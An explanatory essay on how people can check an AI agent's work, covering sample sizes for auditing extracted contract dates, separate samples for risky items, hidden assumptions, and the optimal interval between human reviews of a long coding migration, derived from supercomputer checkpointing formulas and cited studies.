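With 60 errors, q is about 5% for a sample of 149, so a pass raises her confidence from 50% to 96%. With five errors, q is about 78%, and a pass raises her confidence only to 56%. She would have to check about 1,350 contracts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. If five wrong dates could do serious harm, sampling is the wrong method, which is why she reads all the million-dollar contracts.

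Bańka and Chudziak found the same pattern in simulated checks of published claims. They assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes, so their experiments illustrate the formula but don't test how people actually check.

Requiring a sample with no errors also means rejecting some good work. If only 0.5% of the dates are wrong, a sample of 149 will contain at least one error 53% of the time. The manager could instead check 236 contracts and allow one error. This gives the same protection against a 2% error rate, but rejects the spreadsheet with 0.5% errors only about a third of the time. She has to choose the rule and the sample size before she starts, because these formulas don't apply if she keeps sampling until the result looks acceptable.

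### Why risky contracts need their own sample

Suppose 100 of the 3,000 contracts have amendments, and the agent overlooks the amendment in 20 of them. A random sample of 149 from all the contracts includes about five amended ones and has a 36% chance of missing all 20 errors. A separate random sample of 14 amended contracts has at least a 95% chance of including an error.

Real error rates can vary this much. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined an AI system that extracted information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Besides the 24 random decisions, experts in the clinical trial project reviewed the 40 in which the model had expressed least confidence, and disagreed with five of them.

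Each sample supports a conclusion only about the group it came from. To be 95% confident in both conclusions together, the manager can split the 5% risk of error between them, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) does for audits with several conclusions. With a 2.5% risk for each conclusion, the samples grow from 149 to 183 and from 14 to 17.

### Errors that sampling misses

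Suppose the manager next asks the agent which contracts the hospital can still cancel this year and how much that would save. The agent assumes that every contract requires 30 days' notice, when many require 90. The renewal dates are right and the sums add up, but the list of contracts to cancel is wrong.

If the analysis contains 200 figures and states this assumption once, a random sample of 20 items has a 10% chance of including it. Even a reviewer who checks all 200 figures could miss the problem, because each is correct if the notice period is 30 days. The circular models that predicted who would leave a company had the same kind of fault, since their scores were correct for a label the agent had invented.

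She therefore needs to read every assumption directly. The agent can list them, along with what would change if each were false, but it may leave out some that it hasn't identified as assumptions. So she should also work backwards from the main result and ask what must be true for each step to hold. This is difficult even for people who are trying to check an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that built-in assumptions were one of the main challenges.

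### How often to check a 40-hour migration

The contracts are separate, so a wrong date in one doesn't affect the next. In a software migration, later work depends on earlier work. If the agent stores every booking in the wrong time zone on Monday, it may spend the rest of the week writing code that has to change.

Suppose the developer checks the work after every τ hours, and each check costs c hours. The agent takes wrong turns at an average rate of λ per hour. The next check catches each one, and the agent then redoes all the work since the previous check. An interval therefore costs c for the check plus, on average, λτ × τ for the repeated work. Dividing by τ gives the extra cost per hour of work:

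c/τ + λτ

Checking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

τ = √(c/λ)

If a check takes 10 minutes and the agent makes one wrong turn per eight working hours (480 minutes), the best interval between checks is √(10 × 480), or about 69 minutes. If it makes one wrong turn per 80 hours, the best interval is about 219 minutes, which is only about three times longer even though wrong turns are ten times rarer. The table shows how much time different intervals add to the 40-hour job.

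| Time between checks | One wrong turn per 8 hours | One wrong turn per 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 27.9 hours | 26.8 hours |
| 30 minutes | 15.8 hours | 13.6 hours |
| 69 minutes | 11.5 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 2 hours | 13.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 219 minutes | 20.1 hours | 3.7 hours |

The more often the developer checks, the closer she is to collaborating with the agent rather than delegating to it. If the agent went wrong every hour, the best interval would be about 24 minutes, and she would in effect be working alongside it. At 219 minutes, she checks about twice a day and can do other work in between. By this formula, a single check at the end is better than two only if the agent goes wrong less than once in 4,800 hours. That result unrealistically assumes she could judge 40 hours of work in ten minutes.

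### The same problem in supercomputing

Engineers have studied this trade-off for decades because large supercomputers can fail several times a day. Programs on these machines periodically save their state, called a checkpoint, so they can restart from there after a crash. If saving takes C hours and crashes come every μ hours on average, the Young/Daly formula gives the best interval between checkpoints as about √(2μC) hours.

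Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues explain in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* why the 2 disappears for silent errors, which corrupt the results without stopping the program. A crash is obvious at once and, on average, comes halfway through an interval, so it wastes half the interval's work, whereas a silent error stays hidden until the next check and wastes all of it. If checking takes time V and saving takes time C, the best interval becomes √(μ(V + C)). This is the developer's formula, with c = V + C and μ = 1/λ. If she could notice every wrong turn immediately, she could save the work every 98 minutes instead of checking it every 69.

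The order of checking and saving also matters, because a version the agent saves before anyone checks it may already contain the error. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, modelled a machine that kept only its last three saved states and discovered errors after a delay. Saving about every 100 minutes gave about a 1 in 2,600 chance, over a ten-day run, that all three states were corrupt when an error was discovered. When each save took less time, the best interval between saves fell to less than 35 minutes, but the risk rose to one half because the three states covered a shorter period. The developer should therefore save a version after each successful check and keep the old ones, which takes little effort with ordinary version-control software.

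### Changing the assumptions

The simple formula assumes that wrong turns are rare enough for redone work to go right. If the developer checked only every eight hours and the agent went wrong every eight hours on average, the redone work would often go wrong too. In that case the simple formula gives about 41 extra hours for the job. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula that allows for repeated failures, and it gives about 71 hours. The correction is small at sensible intervals, and the exact formula shortens the best intervals only from 69 and 219 minutes to about 64 and 214.

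The paper tested its formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each with about a 5% chance of error. For checks that took as much work as one, four or 16 steps, the formula correctly predicted that checking every four, eight or 16 steps, respectively, would take the least work overall. A program did the checking without error, so the experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well the formula works with human reviewers.

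Human checks are also unlikely to take a fixed ten minutes. Suppose the developer spends two minutes remembering where the project stands, then one minute reading each ten minutes of agent work. Only the two minutes affect the best interval, because her total reading time is the same however she divides it, and the interval falls to about 31 minutes. If checks took no fixed amount of time, she should check every step, as Zhao and colleagues also find.

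Another reason to check more often is that checks can miss mistakes. If each check has an independent 40% chance of catching a wrong turn, the agent works for an average of 2.5 intervals before the developer catches it, and the best interval falls from 69 to about 44 minutes. In practice, someone who overlooks a mistake once is likely to overlook it again, so a different kind of check may help more than a second look. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues show that quick checks between slower ones can be worthwhile even if they miss some errors. For the migration, automatic tests could run every few minutes between the developer's reviews.

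The formula also gives the same weight to an hour of the agent's time as to an hour of the developer's. If she can do other work while the agent redoes its work, she might count an agent hour as a tenth of one of hers. This has the same effect as making wrong turns ten times rarer, so the best interval rises from 69 to 219 minutes. But if customers are waiting for the new system, the agent's delays matter more and she should check more often.

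### Do intermediate checks save time?

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested planned checks with 48 people supervising a simulated agent. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. In one condition, participants checked only at the end. In the other, they also checked at points chosen by a model that accounts for the time needed to find the first wrong step.

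The intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. This makes sense because, with only a final check, people have to redo almost everything after an early error but very little after a late one. Each check also took 38% less time when participants had fewer steps to review, which is further evidence that review time isn't fixed.

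The researchers put an error in six of each participant's seven tasks, and the tasks took about four minutes, so the percentages may not apply to a 40-hour migration with a better agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to these agents.

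### Estimating the rate of wrong turns

The developer doesn't know λ when she starts, but she could estimate it from a published time horizon. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on, much as radioactive atoms decay. An agent with a 50% horizon of h hours would then have λ = 0.693/h. A 40-hour horizon would mean one failure per 58 hours and, if each check takes ten minutes, an interval of about 186 minutes between checks.

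But those 58 hours are the time the work would take a person. If the agent does eight hours of that work in one hour, failures come eight times as often in real time, and the interval between checks falls to about 66 minutes. Benchmarks also count only failures that remain at the end, not wrong turns that the agent corrects by doing extra work.

Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that horizon data can't establish this. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are hard and half are easy, and each has a constant failure rate. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the remaining attempts are mostly at easy ones and the average failure rate falls. In Zhao's experiments, two models made more mistakes on the same first steps when the task was longer, so the failure rate may also depend on the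 task's length.

The developer's own records are therefore a better guide. If she checks every hour at first and finds two wrong turns in 16 hours, she can estimate one every eight hours and adjust the interval as she learns more. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. If it is four times too high, she will check twice as often as she should, which adds only 25% to the extra time.

She can also vary the intervals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that checks at fixed intervals suit stable conditions, while in uncertain work people should step in when a problem arises. She could review the agent's plan for the new database before it moves any bookings, and tell it to stop if the two databases hold different numbers of bookings.
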